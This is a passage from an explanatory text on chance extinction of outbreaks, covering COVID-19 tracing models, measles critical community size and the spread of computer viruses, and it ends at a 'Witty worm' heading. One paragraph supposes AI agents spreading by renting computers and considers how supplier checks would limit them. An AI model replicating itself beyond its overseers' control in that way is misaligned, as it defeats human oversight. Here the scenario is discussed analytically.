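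Contact tracing can prevent some transmission before symptoms, because a traced person can go into quarantine before falling ill. In simulations by Fraser and colleagues, perfect tracing reduced transmission by up to a further factor of four when isolation was more than 90 per cent effective. Tracing added little when θ, the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms, was low, because isolation was already enough. It also added little when θ was very high. They predicted that isolation and effective tracing together would control smallpox. They thought tracing was probably unfeasible for influenza, because people fall ill about two days after infection and stay infectious for only three or four days.

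Their first equation for tracing treated a person's isolation and the tracing of their contacts as independent. Compared with simulations, it overestimated the benefit of tracing, sometimes substantially, unless isolation was perfect. Tracers start from known cases, so when they miss a case, they also fail to trace the people that person infected.

A delay between falling ill and going into isolation has the same effect as a higher θ. Late in Hong Kong's SARS outbreak, patients still waited two days or more to enter hospital, although the delays had been longer at the start. Such delays mattered less for SARS because patients were not very infectious in their first days of illness.

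### A model of the first weeks of COVID-19

In *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts* (February 2020), Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues modelled whether isolation and contact tracing could contain the new coronavirus in places where it had only just arrived. They used a branching process to simulate outbreaks that began with 5, 20 or 40 cases, with an R0 of 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5. They set the dispersion parameter *k* to 0.16, the estimate for SARS, so a few cases caused most infections.

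For each case, the model first drew the number of people it could infect and the time of each potential infection. An infection happened only if the case was not yet in isolation at that time. Traced people went into isolation as soon as they developed symptoms, but not before. Untraced people went into isolation after a further delay, which averaged 3.8 days in the short-delay version, based on SARS in Singapore, and 9.1 days in the long-delay version, based on the early weeks in Wuhan.

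Hellewell and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of conditions. They counted an outbreak as controlled if no new infections occurred between 12 and 16 weeks after the first cases, and assumed that an outbreak reaching 5,000 cases was too large to control in that time. Their baseline had an R0 of 2.5, 20 starting cases, the short delay, and 15 per cent of transmission before symptoms.

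In the baseline scenario, tracers had to find 80 per cent of contacts to control 90 per cent of outbreaks. Tracing less than 50 per cent of contacts was enough in most scenarios with an R0 of 1.5. Controlling more than half of outbreaks required tracing over 70 per cent of contacts at an R0 of 2.5 and over 90 per cent at an R0 of 3.5.

The results were very sensitive to delay and to missed cases. With 80 per cent of contacts traced, the chance of control fell from 89 to 31 per cent when the delay was long instead of short. It fell to 37 per cent if one case in ten never had noticeable symptoms, because in the model those people were never isolated and their contacts could not be traced.

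The number of starting cases also made a large difference. With five, more than 40 per cent of outbreaks ended without any tracing, and much of that was due to chance. The equation for *q* gives an extinction probability of about 0.79 for a single case when R0 is 2.5 and *k* is 0.16, so five cases would all fail to start a lasting chain of transmission about 32 per cent of the time even without isolation. For 20 cases the figure is about 1 per cent. With 40 starting cases, tracing 80 per cent of contacts controlled fewer than 80 per cent of outbreaks.

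Thompson, Bansal and colleagues consider an outbreak that fades out by chance fundamentally different from one brought under control. Hellewell and colleagues counted both as control, which is reasonable for predicting whether an outbreak will end but misleading for judging whether measures that succeeded with five cases would work against a hundred. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues also list other definitions of control, such as keeping R below 1 or severe cases below a chosen limit. An outbreak could meet either of these without ending.

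Hellewell and colleagues conclude in their abstract that highly effective tracing and isolation would be enough in most scenarios. In the discussion, they conclude that isolation and tracing alone would be insufficient in most plausible scenarios. Both can be true if tracing is rarely that effective, but a reader who saw only the abstract would probably have been too optimistic.

### Why the measures worked for SARS and not for COVID-19

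SARS spread to several countries and killed about 800 people before it was contained. By 28 February 2020, the day Hellewell and colleagues published their model, China had nearly 80,000 confirmed cases of COVID-19 and the disease had reached at least 51 countries and territories, according to *What further should be done to control COVID-19 outbreaks* (He, 2020).

The two viruses differed most in when symptoms appeared relative to infectiousness. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that SARS was far easier to control because people tended to develop symptoms before they became infectious, while people with COVID-19 often became infectious first. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* estimated θ, the share of transmission from people without symptoms,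 at 0.62 (range 0.50 to 0.92). At an R0 of 2.5, immediate and perfect isolation of everyone with symptoms would therefore leave R at about 1.55, compared with about 0.38 if θ were 0.15, the baseline that Hellewell and colleagues used.

The higher value of θ covers all transmission that did not come from direct contact with a person who had symptoms, while the 15 per cent baseline covers only transmission before symptoms. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* cites an estimate that a third to a half of transmission came from people who had not yet fallen ill. This is still at least twice the baseline and above the 30 per cent that Hellewell and colleagues used as a less favourable case.

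*Time from Symptom Onset* also warns that θ changes during an outbreak. Suppose that each case infects 0.9 people before symptoms and 2.1 afterwards, so that R0 is 3 and θ is 30 per cent. If isolation prevents two-thirds of the later infections, R falls to 1.6 and the share of transmission before symptoms rises to 56 per cent. Multiplying this share by the original R0 gives about 1.7, which wrongly suggests that isolation could never bring R below 1. Multiplying it by the current R gives the correct figure of 0.9. A high share of transmission without symptoms may therefore partly result from good isolation.

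Tracing can also break down as cases accumulate. In many of the scenarios where Hellewell and colleagues' simulated outbreaks were controlled, the worst week brought 25 to 100 new cases. With 20 contacts each, 100 cases would give tracers 2,000 people to find, and the model did not limit how many they could trace. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* describes how, when capacity is limited, the growing workload leaves more and more chains of infection unobserved. R then rises, and by that point there are too many cases for the outbreak to be likely to die out by chance.

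*Containment, Contact Tracing and Asymptomatic Transmission of Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* used a branching process with two types of case and found that untraced cases were a serious problem for containment. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review, reports a more optimistic result from a model by Keeling and colleagues, in which tracing 71 per cent of contacts reduced R from 3 to below 1. That model assumed that tracers reached every traced contact before the contact infected anyone else, which is difficult when people become infectious before they fall ill.

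The model by Hellewell and colleagues also began with a single group of at most 40 cases, whereas the virus established more than a thousand separate lineages in the UK alone. Each introduction could start a new outbreak, so even if authorities had a 90 per cent chance of containing each one, they would have about a 65 per cent chance of failing to contain at least one of ten.

*Containment, Contact Tracing and Asymptomatic Transmission* credits tracing and isolation with controlling both SARS and MERS. The evidence from MERS is weaker. Some estimates of its *k* are so low that most single introductions would die out without any measures, so we can't tell from a record of contained introductions how many would have ended anyway.

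Some countries, including New Zealand and South Korea, pursued local elimination of COVID-19, but they did more than isolate people with symptoms. Widespread testing can find infected people who feel well, so isolation can prevent more of the transmission. In October 2021 the Chinese city of Zunyi found one infected person through routine testing of people returning from high-risk areas. It quarantined that person's close contacts and then ran three rounds of testing in its central districts. To study this outbreak, *Effects of contact tracing and nucleic acid testing on the COVID-19 outbreak* added testing and vaccination to the model by Hellewell and colleagues.

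### Tracing people infected together

Tracers usually look for the people whom a known case may have infected. When transmission is very uneven, it can be more useful to look for the person who infected the case. With an R0 of 2.5 and a *k* of 0.16, an average case infects 2.5 people, but the source of a randomly chosen case infected about 19 on average, because people who infect many others are the source of more cases. Finding the source could lead tracers to about 18 other infected people.

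*Critical Thresholds in Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions for Epidemic Control* (2025) compares four levels of contact tracing and describes the most thorough, which follows every chain of transmission in both directions, as too expensive to be practical.

Zhang and Favero (2025), in *Sideward contact tracing in an epidemic model with mixing groups*, studied a more limited method, in which tracers look only for people infected at the same gathering as a diagnosed case. This breaks the usual assumption that infected people transmit independently, because one person's diagnosis can shorten the infectious periods of everyone else infected at that gathering. They restored independence by treating everyone infected at one gathering as a single unit, whose offspring are the new groups that its members infect. The usual equation then gives the extinction probability of a line started by one group.

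A founder from elsewhere needs a separate calculation, as in the coupon surveys discussed earlier, because it has no companions through whom tracers could find it. The probability that all *n* founders fail is still *q*ⁿ, because the dependence exists only within groups.

Suppose that people infected together are each equally likely to recover unnoticed or to be diagnosed first, and that tracing isolates the whole group as soon as one of them is diagnosed. Without tracing, a group of ten stops spreading the disease only after ten separate recoveries or diagnoses. With tracing, each of these events has an even chance of ending the whole group's transmission, so it takes just under two on average. A larger group infects others faster, but its next recovery or diagnosis also comes sooner, so the average number of infections between events is the same for any group size. Ten traced people therefore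 cause about as many infections as two untraced people. For a pair infected together, tracing prevents only a quarter of the infections they would otherwise cause.

Tracing of this kind works best for large gatherings, but large gatherings also spread more disease. When Zhang and Favero raised the average attendance from 5 to 20 without changing how often gatherings occurred, R before tracing rose from 3 to about 14. Even perfect tracing left R well above 1. Their model assumes that tracing happens instantly, so it probably overstates the benefit.

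### Travel measures and the number of introductions

Authorities can also try to reduce the number of founders. *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (Arino, Djuikem and Hurford, 2026) models a disease that travellers carry from one community to another. With an R0 of 2 in the destination, one newly infected arrival started an outbreak in about 33 per cent of simulations, and six did so in about 90 per cent. These figures fit *q*ⁿ closely, since 0.67⁶ is 0.09. The chance for a single arrival is below the 50 per cent that constant rates would give, probably because detected cases transmit much less in this model, which makes transmission more uneven.

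Testing travellers before departure made almost no difference to the size of the outbreak at the destination when R there was 1.5. The tests could not detect people infected too recently to be infectious yet, and these people continued to arrive. Quarantine on arrival substantially reduced the outbreak only if it began early and cut travellers' infectious contacts by more than about 80 per cent.

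Arino and colleagues also compared different signals for starting a full travel ban. With an R0 of 1.5 in both communities and no ban, an average of 49.4 per cent of people in the destination caught the disease. This fell to 13.3 per cent if a ban began as soon as the destination detected its first case. That ban came on about day 73 on average, often after undetected arrivals had already started local spread. A ban that began after more than 60 cases had been detected in the community of origin worked better. A ban that began only after the destination had detected 11 cases of its own reduced infections by less than 20 per cent.

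The benefit of a travel ban depended almost entirely on how early it began, regardless of the number of cases abroad used to trigger it. When the local R is above 1, travel measures help either by stopping travel before anyone infected arrives or by keeping infected arrivals so few that all the chains of transmission they start may die out. At an R of 1.5, with constant transmission and recovery rates, the chains started by 20 infected arrivals would all die out about 0.03 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for two arrivals.

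If local measures keep R below 1, the destination does not have to rely on luck. With an R of 0.8, 20 infected arrivals lead to about 100 infections in total, including their own, before the outbreak ends. Arino and colleagues therefore recommend combining early border measures with local ones. They did not fit their model to data, so its dates and percentages illustrate the timing problem and do not forecast any particular epidemic.

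Nunavut's experience is consistent with their advice. This territory in northern Canada required travellers to quarantine for two weeks in southern cities before flying in, and it reported no COVID-19 cases until November 2020. Nunavut is also remote and has few points of entry, so the quarantine may be only part of the reason.

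## Disappearance after a large outbreak: measles and critical community size

An infection that avoids early chance extinction and gets past isolation and border controls can still disappear later, because a major outbreak leaves too few people to infect. People who recover from measles are immune for life, so the virus needs a steady supply of children who have not had it. After an epidemic has infected most of them, each case causes fewer than one new case on average, and the number infected falls until births have rebuilt the supply. The virus survives only if at least one chain of infection lasts until then.

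Epidemiologists call the loss of the last chain of transmission a fade-out. The critical community size is the smallest host population in which an infection persists without reintroduction. The British statistician Maurice Bartlett introduced the idea in his work on measles. According to *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016), he noted that deterministic models and chance models differ most between epidemics, when so few people are infected that the disease can die out by chance.

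### The first epidemic

Measles reached the Faroe Islands in 1846, Fiji in 1875 and southern Greenland in 1951, and each time it infected nearly everyone within months. Conlan and Grenfell (2007), in *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles*, compared the length of such a first epidemic with the time births take to make a second one possible. Cases can increase again only when the susceptible share of the population exceeds 1/R0. The table gives the time needed to reach that threshold in a population of constant size, counted from the end of the first epidemic.

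| R0 | Still susceptible after the first epidemic | Share needed for growth | Wait at 20 births per 1,000 a year | Wait at 40 births per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 23 years | 12 years |
| 5 | 0.7% | 20% | 11 years | 5 years |
| 20 | almost none | 5% | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |

The infection cannot last that long. At an R0 of 2, each case at the end of the epidemic causes about 0.41 others, so after 13 generations 100,000 cases shrink to fewer than one. At the generation time of measles, that takes about five months. Conlan and Grenfell conclude that a disease like measles essentially eradicates itself the first time it enters a well-mixed population.

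This makes the origin of measles hard to explain. The virus needs a large, well-mixed population to persist, but when it first emerged in such a population it would have run out of susceptible people and died out. Conlan and Grenfell think the best explanation is that early cities and their surrounding settlements were not well mixed. A disease that spreads slowly from place to place may still be circulating in one settlement when births have replenished the supply of susceptible people in another.

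### The trough between later epidemics

Once measles is established, its survival depends on the number of births. A city of 300,000 with 20 births per 1,000 people a year gains 6,000 susceptible children a year. If nearly all of them catch measles and carry it for about two weeks, an average of some 230 people are infected at any time. Only about 80 of them are infectious, because the virus develops in the body for roughly eight days before the five-day infectious period begins.

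Far fewer people are infected between epidemics. Suppose that 23 people are infected, a tenth of the average, and that each infects one other on average while the number of susceptible children recovers. If infection and recovery happen at constant rates, the chance that all 23 chains of transmission end within ten generations, or about four months, is 11 per cent. With five people infected it is 62 per cent, and with 230 it is negligible. In a real trough, the risk of extinction is higher at first because each case then causes fewer than one other on average.

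*Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) derives a critical population size by treating the fluctuations around the average number of infected people as a bell curve. The disease dies out quickly if the curve reaches down to zero. Let *m* be the average share of the population that is infected, which is the birth rate multiplied by the duration of infection. In the simplest version of the model, a population of *N* has about *mN* people infected on average, with a standard deviation of about √(*N*/R0). The average lies *z* standard deviations above zero when

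$$N \approx \frac{z^2}{m^2R_0}.$$

With the birth rate and duration above and an R0 of 20, a margin of two standard deviations requires about 340,000 people, and a margin of three requires about 765,000. The calculation ignores the school year, which makes epidemics larger and the troughs after them deeper. In this calculation, halving either the birth rate or the duration quadruples the number of people needed, which is why the threshold is so sensitive to the details of an infection.

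### English and American cities, and nineteen islands

Bartlett studied measles in English cities in 1957 and American cities in 1960. He counted a fade-out when three or more weeks passed with no new reported cases. He estimated mathematically that a city needed at least 2,500 cases a year to avoid breaks in transmission, though 30 would be enough if they were perfectly spaced. But in the records, fade-outs occurred in cities with fewer than 4,000 to 5,000 cases a year. Bartlett therefore put the critical community size at 250,000 to 300,000 inhabitants.

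Travellers can bring measles back to a city before anyone notices that it has gone, which makes the threshold look lower than it is. Black (1966), in *Measles Endemicity in Insular Populations*, tried to reduce this problem by examining monthly case reports from 19 island communities between 1949 and 1964. The table gives eight of them. To estimate the share of cases that were reported, Black compared the reports with the number of children who reached their first birthday.

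| Islands | Population | New susceptible children a year | Share of cases reported | Months with reported measles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 550,000 | 16,700 | 24% | 100% |
| Fiji | 346,000 | 13,400 | 8% | 64% |
| Iceland | 160,000 | 4,490 | 45% | 61% |
| French Polynesia | 75,000 | 2,690 | 27% | 8% |
| Guam | 63,000 | 2,200 | 11% | 80% |
| Tonga | 57,000 | 2,040 | 28% | 12% |
| Bermuda | 41,000 | 1,130 | 10% | 51% |
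| Niue | 4,700 | 225 | 21% | 5% |

Measles faded out on every island Black studied except Hawaii. Guam and Bermuda had more measles than expected for their population size, which Black attributed to their large transient military populations and frequent flights. Hawaii had more travel than Guam, so reintroduction may have hidden fade-outs there too.

Incomplete reporting causes the opposite error. If Fiji's doctors reported 8 per cent of cases, a month with ten cases had a 43 per cent chance of having none reported. Measles may therefore have been rare rather than absent during some of Fiji's gaps, although Black describes many of them as clear breaks.

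Measles epidemics lasted longer where people lived farther apart. Black used data from seven communities with similar numbers of births to estimate that an epidemic in the most crowded conditions would die out in about four months. He concluded that measles could fade out in a closely settled population of 350,000 and possibly one of more than 500,000. In a scattered population it might persist with fewer people, but probably not fewer than 200,000. Communities of several hundred thousand people did not exist before the first river-valley civilisations, so he argued that measles in its present form could not be more than about 6,000 years old.

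### Why early models lost measles too often

Chance models of measles long predicted more fade-outs than the records showed. Keeling and Grenfell (1997), in *Disease extinction and community size*, traced the error to how the models represented the duration of infection. Modellers usually assume that people recover at a constant rate because it simplifies the mathematics, but real infectious periods vary much less than this implies. When Keeling and Grenfell used a more realistic distribution, the predicted critical community size came much closer to the observed one.

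This might work because, as with the worms, less variable lifetimes make chance extinction less likely. If everyone were infectious for the same length of time, the chains of infection from the 23 people infected in the trough would all die out within ten generations about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent under constant rates.

That comparison holds the size of the trough fixed, but a different distribution of infectious periods can also change the epidemic cycle and therefore the trough. Keeling and Grenfell returned to the question in *Understanding the persistence of measles* (2002) because their result appeared to conflict with rigorous mathematical theory. They fitted each model separately to the two-year cycle in the data, allowing the strength of seasonal variation to differ between models, and only then compared persistence. They also distinguished the pattern of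 fade-outs in the records from the time until an infection first disappears, which is easier to analyse mathematically. These two measures need not agree, because imported cases restart epidemics in the records.

Conlan, Rohani and colleagues (2009) weakened the 1997 explanation further in *Resolving the impact of waiting time distributions on the persistence of measles*. They found that comparisons between models depended heavily on the statistical measure of persistence. They introduced two measures, one for fade-outs after an epidemic and one for fade-outs after the infection first invades. Whichever measure they used, models with suitable parameters predicted similar critical community sizes. The duration of infection still matters, but its variation from person to person probably does not set the threshold for measles.

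### How sharp is the threshold?

Published estimates of the critical community size for measles range from 250,000 to 500,000 people. Differences in data and definitions explain some of this range, but there is probably no single exact number. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues criticised the idea of an exact cut-off in a 2005 review of population thresholds in wildlife disease. The chance of a fade-out falls gradually as a population grows, so any cut-off depends on how low the risk must be to count as persistence and on the length of the record. A city that loses measles once every 20 years on average has about a 60 per cent chance of showing no fade-out in a ten-year record.

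The critical community size also falls as the birth rate rises. The simple formula predicts that doubling births from 20 to 40 per 1,000 would cut it to a quarter. Conlan and Grenfell's simulations, which include seasonal changes in transmission, also showed a fall, but their paper gives it as fivefold in one passage and twofold in another.

However, their simulated critical size doubled as births increased from 15 to 30 per 1,000. Measles follows a two-year cycle in this range, and extra births make the large epidemic larger and the trough after it deeper. At about 30 births per 1,000, the cycle switches to one epidemic a year, the troughs become much shallower and the critical size drops.

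Vaccination reduces the supply of susceptible children much as a lower birth rate does. In England and Wales, moderate levels of measles vaccination did not noticeably change the critical size. Conlan and Grenfell predict a much larger increase in a country with a high birth rate, high transmission and strong seasonality, where vaccination could make epidemics occur every two years instead of every year. A large increase did occur for whooping cough in England and Wales, where *Estimating the Duration of Pertussis Immunity Using Epidemiological Signatures* found a critical size of 150,000 to 250,000 before vaccination and 800,000 to 1 million afterwards.

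Total population is only a proxy for the number of susceptible people. *Think globally, act locally*, which compared measles across countries, found that the number of unvaccinated births predicted months with few reported cases even after allowing for population size. It interprets this as evidence that fade-out depends more on the absolute number of susceptible people than on their share of the population.

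### Reintroduction from larger cities

Measles repeatedly died out in small English towns, but travellers always brought it back from cities above the critical size. Conlan and Grenfell describe these arrivals as sparks that restarted epidemics in smaller settlements and produced waves of measles across England and Wales. A group of towns can also sustain a disease that no single town could, if their epidemics are out of step. If ten towns are each free of measles 30 per cent of the time, all ten are free at once 30 per cent of the time when their cycles coincide, but only about 0.0006 per cent of the time when their cycles are independent.

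Metcalf, Hampson and colleagues (2013), in *Persistence in Epidemic Metapopulations*, estimated how much reintroduction helps diseases persist by comparing 40 island countries with 138 others. They assumed that infected travellers reach islands less often, and adjusted for unvaccinated children, economic development and migration. They counted an extinction when a country reported cases one year and none the next. Measles was about 1.5 times as likely to disappear from an island country as from another country (uncertainty range 1.07 to 2.16). The estimates were about 1.9 for rubella and 2.3 for whooping cough.

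The estimate is rough, because a country may report no cases when it has a few, and surveillance may differ between islands and mainland countries in ways the adjustment missed. Counting only whole years without cases also misses shorter fade-outs. Some people have proposed that vaccination campaigns with limited supplies could skip communities below the critical size, since measles will die out there anyway. Metcalf and colleagues point out that this makes sense only if such communities do little to reinfect one another. Until outbreaks in Wales shortly before their study, measles persisted in the UK only through links between places, yet its presence in the country as a whole still appeared robust.

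### Machines in place of children

A computer worm that needs a particular security hole can also run out of hosts. Newly connected machines play the role of births, and patching resembles immunity. If the owners of a network replaced a fifth of their machines each year, new hosts would arrive at 200 per 1,000 a year, ten times the birth rate in the measles example. With everything else unchanged, the simple formula would give a critical size one hundredth as large, about 3,400 machines instead of 340,000. The comparison holds only if new machines arrive with the hole still open. Supplying them already patched is like vaccinating at birth and, as with whooping cough, could greatly raise the number of machines the worm needs to persist, even if some stayed vulnerable.

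Immunity in software is less dependable than immunity to measles. Infection with one strain of measles protects against all the others, but a patch for one security hole doesn't protect against the next, so a newly discovered hole can make every patched machine susceptible on the same day. A machine cleaned but not patched is immediately susceptible again. But an automatic update can protect most of a network within days, without any machine being infected first.

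A worm can also stay on its host for more than two weeks. If each copy lasted six months, with everything else as in the measles example, the critical size would fall from 340,000 to about 2,000. A copy could also lie dormant in a backup or on a machine that is switched off, and start again when the supply of hosts had recovered. Measles has no equivalent, but the chickenpox virus stays latent in people who have recovered. It can become active again decades later as shingles, and a child can catch chickenpox from someone with shingles. Black put the critical community size for chickenpox at less than 1,000.

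Computer worms may benefit less than measles from reintroduction. Measles can return to a town where it has died out because infected people take time to travel between towns, which keeps the towns' epidemics out of step. A worm that can reach any connected machine may run out of hosts everywhere at about the same time, unless private networks or slow methods of spreading delay it.

For AI agents, the comparison with measles depends on what counts as a host. Agents do not use up the computers they rent, because each machine can be rented again afterwards. With no immunity, their numbers would not fall into a trough for lack of hosts, and they would behave more like an infection that people can catch again as soon as they recover. But if suppliers responded to a large outbreak by checking their customers, each supplier's computers would all become unavailable to the agents at once.

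## Why most computer viruses never spread

The worms in the earlier sections were imaginary, but researchers have collected thousands of real self-copying programs, and most have hardly spread. By 1997 more than 10,000 viruses for personal computers existed, according to *Fighting Computer Viruses*, an article by Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues at IBM. IBM had monitored several hundred thousand PCs since 1990, and only about 5 per cent of the viruses had ever turned up on them, many just once. Chance extinction is one possible reason, since a new virus may start from a single infected machine. It is hard to distinguish from other possible reasons, because a virus that died out on its third machine leaves much the same record as one that nobody released.

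### The zoo and the wild

Antivirus researchers exchanged samples, so a virus could be in every laboratory's collection without having infected a single user. They called viruses known only from collections "zoo" viruses, and described those found on users' machines as "in the wild".

Joe Wells, an antivirus researcher in California, kept thousands of viruses on floppy disks in his bedroom closet and infected a PC to see how they spread (Los Angeles Times, *Cyberspace Sherlocks Hunt Virus Vandals*). In July 1993 he started the WildList, a regular list of the viruses that a network of experts had found in the wild. The compilers included a virus only if a participant had received a sample and identified it, and they removed any virus that nobody had reported for over a year (WildList Organization, *The WildList*, February 1995). They also warned that the list did not show which viruses were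 common.

According to Virus Bulletin, which tested antivirus products against the WildList, a virus needed at least two reporters to count fully as in the wild. This rule suited product testing, but it makes the list a poor record of failed introductions, because a virus that infected a few PCs at one company and then disappeared would probably have had one reporter or none.

### What IBM counted

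IBM's researchers wanted to know which viruses reached users and how often. In *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (1992), Kephart and White criticised surveys that relied on people's memories of past infections. They instead recorded infections as they happened in a stable population of PCs. This population was international, with a bias towards the United States, and resembled large companies where people used antivirus software and reported infections to a central team.

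An incident here means a virus entering an organisation from outside, plus every infection it then causes inside. By the end of 1991, there was about one incident per 1,000 PCs each quarter. The rate was still about the same in 1995, when White, Kephart and Chess published *Computer Viruses*.

In 1992 IBM's collection held more than 700 viruses, and 15 to 20 per cent of them had appeared in incidents. By 1995 it held thousands, and the share was below 10 per cent. The number of viruses in circulation had also risen, but more slowly than the collection. In 1991 the ten most common viruses accounted for 69 per cent of incidents. The rest involved 73 other viruses, half of which IBM saw only once.

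IBM's count of viruses in the wild is incomplete. In 1991 the researchers saw 69 different viruses outside North America and only 35 within it, so the count depended on where they looked. They could easily have missed a virus that circulated mainly among students or home users.

The incidents also serve as a record of introductions, because IBM counted those that ended immediately as well as those that grew. At one incident per 1,000 PCs each quarter, the several hundred thousand PCs had hundreds of introductions a quarter. If the viruses had had an R0 of 1.5 inside these organisations, with constant rates, about a third of those introductions would have become large outbreaks. Very large incidents were always rare, and Kephart and White concluded that no virus could sustain itself in this population, meaning that the effective reproduction number R was below 1.

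The sizes of the incidents fit a branching process well. The average incident involved 3.4 PCs when the organisations were first introducing antivirus measures and 1.6 PCs in 1991. Since the average size is 1/(1 − R), R fell from about 0.71 to about 0.38. The table compares IBM's figures with those for a branching process with constant rates and the same averages.

| | Measures new: IBM | Measures new: model | 1991: IBM | 1991: model |
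|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with at most one infected PC | 63% | 59% | 80% | 73% |
| Incidents with more than five | 12% | 13% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of all infected PCs that were in those larger incidents | 59% | 59% | 19% | 14% |

Kephart and White counted an incident of size zero whenever somebody caught an infected diskette before it reached a PC. The model has no such incidents, which may be why it predicts too few of the smallest ones. A good fit to these sizes suggests that infected PCs passed viruses on more or less independently, though it does not prove that constant rates are the right description.

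Kephart and White credit the fall in incident size largely to antivirus software, trained users and a central team that used a form of contact tracing, removing each reported infection and any connected to it. They had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

### Births, deaths and shared disks

Some viruses did sustain themselves outside the monitored organisations. In 1991, Kephart and White had published a model of how viruses spread. Each day there is some probability that an infected machine infects another, typically through a shared diskette, and some probability that its user finds and removes the virus. The machine can then be infected again. The epidemic threshold is where the infection (birth) rate equals the removal (death) rate, so that R0 is 1.

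White and colleagues note that a virus above the threshold may still die out before it spreads much. In one of their simulations the birth rate was five times the death rate, so with constant rates a single infected machine would fail to start an epidemic 20 per cent of the time (*q* = 1/R0).

In this model, a virus that survives spreads until removals balance new infections, with a share 1 − 1/R0 of all machines infected. The chance that one copy establishes a lasting line is also 1 − 1/R0. With an R0 of 5, both are 80 per cent. Real viruses levelled off at a tiny fraction of the world's PCs. If a virus levelled off at one machine in 1,000, the model would put its R0 at 1.001, and only one in 1,000 single-copy releases would succeed.

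Kephart and colleagues thought it unlikely that so many viruses would lie so close to the threshold. They suspected that the model was wrong to assume that every machine is equally likely to infect every other. In practice, people shared disks and programs with a few others, mostly within the same group. Suppose five colleagues swap disks only with one another. The first infected machine can infect four others, but once three machines are infected, each can infect only the remaining two. The virus therefore runs short of new hosts after very few infections, even though millions of machines elsewhere are clean.

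Local sharing explains why viruses spread slowly. A rival theory by Peter Tippett predicted exponential growth until a virus had infected about 20 per cent of computers. Kephart and White found that an exponential curve fitted to their total number of incidents in the first three quarters of 1990 predicted a ninefold rise by the end of 1991, but the actual rise was 2.5-fold. The Form virus became the most common in the world, but it did not start rising significantly until more than a year after it was first sighted. In simulations, sparse and local sharing also made epidemics less likely and lowered the final level of infection, though not by enough to match the data.

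Other networks can help a virus spread. In 2001 the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani argued that the Internet has no epidemic threshold, because a few machines have very many connections and can keep even a weak virus going, as Physics World's *Internet aids the spread of computer viruses* reports. In eWeek's *Under the Microscope*, a researcher named Lloyd objects that their model lets a cleaned machine catch the virus again and resume spreading it. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie (2006) assumed instead that cleaned machines become immune. They found that a small outbreak stays small if the cure rate is high enough relative to the infection rate, and that the level required depends on how the network is connected. Even where a virus can spread, as on a network with no threshold, one that starts on a poorly connected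 machine can die out before it leaves that machine.

### Chance against the other explanations

Chance alone is unlikely to explain why IBM never saw 95 per cent of known viruses. Suppose every virus had the same R0 and its writer released one copy. With constant rates, 95 per cent would die out only if R0 were about 1.05. If reproduction were as uneven as a dispersion parameter *k* of 0.1 implies, R0 could be about 1.34. With five independent copies of each virus, these figures fall to 1.01 and 1.06, so nearly all viruses would have to be just above the threshold of 1. A writer whose virus failed could also release it again, which would make extinction by chance even less likely.

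Boot viruses, which load when a PC starts up, spread far more successfully than other types. They made up about 10 per cent of known viruses in 1995 but caused nearly 90 per cent of incidents, and the ten most common viruses were all boot viruses. If chance alone had determined which viruses succeeded, all ten would have been boot viruses only about once in ten billion times.

White and colleagues traced the decline of file viruses, which attach themselves to programs, to the operating system. These viruses had caused about half of all incidents a few years earlier. IBM's experiments showed that Windows 3.1 often could not start on a PC with a typical file virus in its memory. Users had to remove the virus to get back to work, even if they didn't know it was there. Most boot viruses did not disturb Windows, so users had no reason to remove them. In the model, Windows greatly raised the death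 rate of file viruses but barely changed that of boot viruses.

In 1994 the IBM group used this explanation to predict that file viruses would keep declining and that boot viruses that were then rare would become common. Both had happened by 1995. Windows 95 later warned users about most changes to the boot sector, and boot viruses declined steeply too.

Changes in the environment also explain why some once-common viruses disappeared. The Brain virus needed PCs that started from a diskette, and it faded when hard disks became standard. Stoned spread only through the first diskette drive, and it declined as PCs switched to smaller diskettes. The file virus Jerusalem was one of the most common in 1990, but IBM recorded five incidents in 1994 and one in the first part of 1995. Chance cannot plausibly remove a virus with thousands of copies while its R0 stays above 1, so these declines can be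 attributed to changed conditions rather than chance.

The data also show that antivirus software did not cause the worldwide changes, although White and colleagues, whose employer sold such software, would have liked to believe that it had. Even old programs could detect all the common viruses, so better detection should have reduced boot and file viruses alike. Watchful users could still have detected and removed many new viruses on the first machine infected, and IBM's records would not include those viruses.

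How many viruses people find also depends on how hard they look. In March 1992, the news media warned that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on huge numbers of PCs on the 6th. People checked their machines, and reports of all viruses rose to record levels. Another virus, Stoned, was reported about three times as often as Michelangelo.

Some viruses failed because of how they were written. The Hare viruses destroyed themselves so soon that they had almost no time to spread, according to a virus alert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Virus Information Only a Click Away*. Researchers can identify such viruses, and those that do not work at all, by running them on a test machine, as Wells did.

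IBM's records cannot show which of the remaining explanations accounts for the thousands of viruses that IBM never saw. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) says that only a small share of viruses appeared in incidents partly because many were below the epidemic threshold. That is plausible, but the records would also be missing any virus that was above the threshold and died out early, or that never left its writer's computer.

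Small outbreaks that died out could explain the viruses that IBM saw only once. If IBM monitored one in 300 of the world's PCs, an outbreak that ended after ten machines would have reached a monitored PC about 3 per cent of the time. A thousand such outbreaks would produce about 33 sightings, nearly all of viruses seen only once. But, as with human infections, the sizes of failed outbreaks cannot by themselves show whether R0 was above 1. To tell whether the viruses died out by chance or because they spread too weakly, we would need to know how many times people had released each virus and how many copies they had started with.

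### The Witty worm

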